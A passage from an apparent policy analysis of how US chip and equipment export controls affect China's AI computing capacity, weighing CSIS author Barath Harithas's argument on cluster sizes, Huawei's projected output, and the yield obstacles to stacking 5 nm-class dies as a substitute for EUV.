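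Neither work concludes that the controls are worthless, and the two-path example shows why. China eventually makes 5 million H100e a year with or without equipment controls, but with them it goes without 15–45 million H100e before then. A few years with less computing power could have lasting effects if AI systems soon do much of the research that improves later systems. If AI instead spreads slowly over decades, a country's eventual output will matter far more than how soon it got there.

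Having enough chips at home affects how widely Chinese companies can use AI, as well as how good their models are. A stronger sceptical argument is that in the slow case, economic gains go to the countries that use AI most widely, whoever makes the chips. American and Chinese companies could then rent computing power or buy AI services from each other. But Washington can restrict rental as well as sales, as the November 2026 rule shows, and Chinese rules on sending data abroad make foreign computing power harder to use.

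CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, contrary to the usual view, that the controls will matter more in the long run. Barath Harithas, who wrote it, thinks national chip totals matter less than whether one Chinese company can gather enough chips to match the largest American training runs. Smuggled, modified and domestic chips can fill clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 processors, and perhaps a million. If a frontier model needs several million by 2030, Harithas expects these sources to fall short.

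The projections partly support Harithas. Huawei's expected output of about 1 million H100e in 2028 would not fill such a cluster even if every chip went to one company, so China would also have to use older, smuggled or rented chips. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, one year's output would be enough for several million H100e if Beijing concentrated it. Whether the limit Harithas predicts lasts beyond 2030 therefore depends mainly on CXMT's memory production and the tools available for it.

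The effect of the EUV denial may also weaken after 2030. Huawei hopes that by 2031 it can stack two layers of 5 nm-class logic to reach the density of a 1.4 nm-class process, and Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the machines needed to bond the layers together. Yield is a much bigger obstacle than the controls. If 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks made from them would work, but at the same defect density only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² AI dies would. Those figures don't include failures in bonding. Huawei could use smaller dies or switch off faulty parts, but the yield would still have to rise a great deal before stacking could replace EUV for AI chips.
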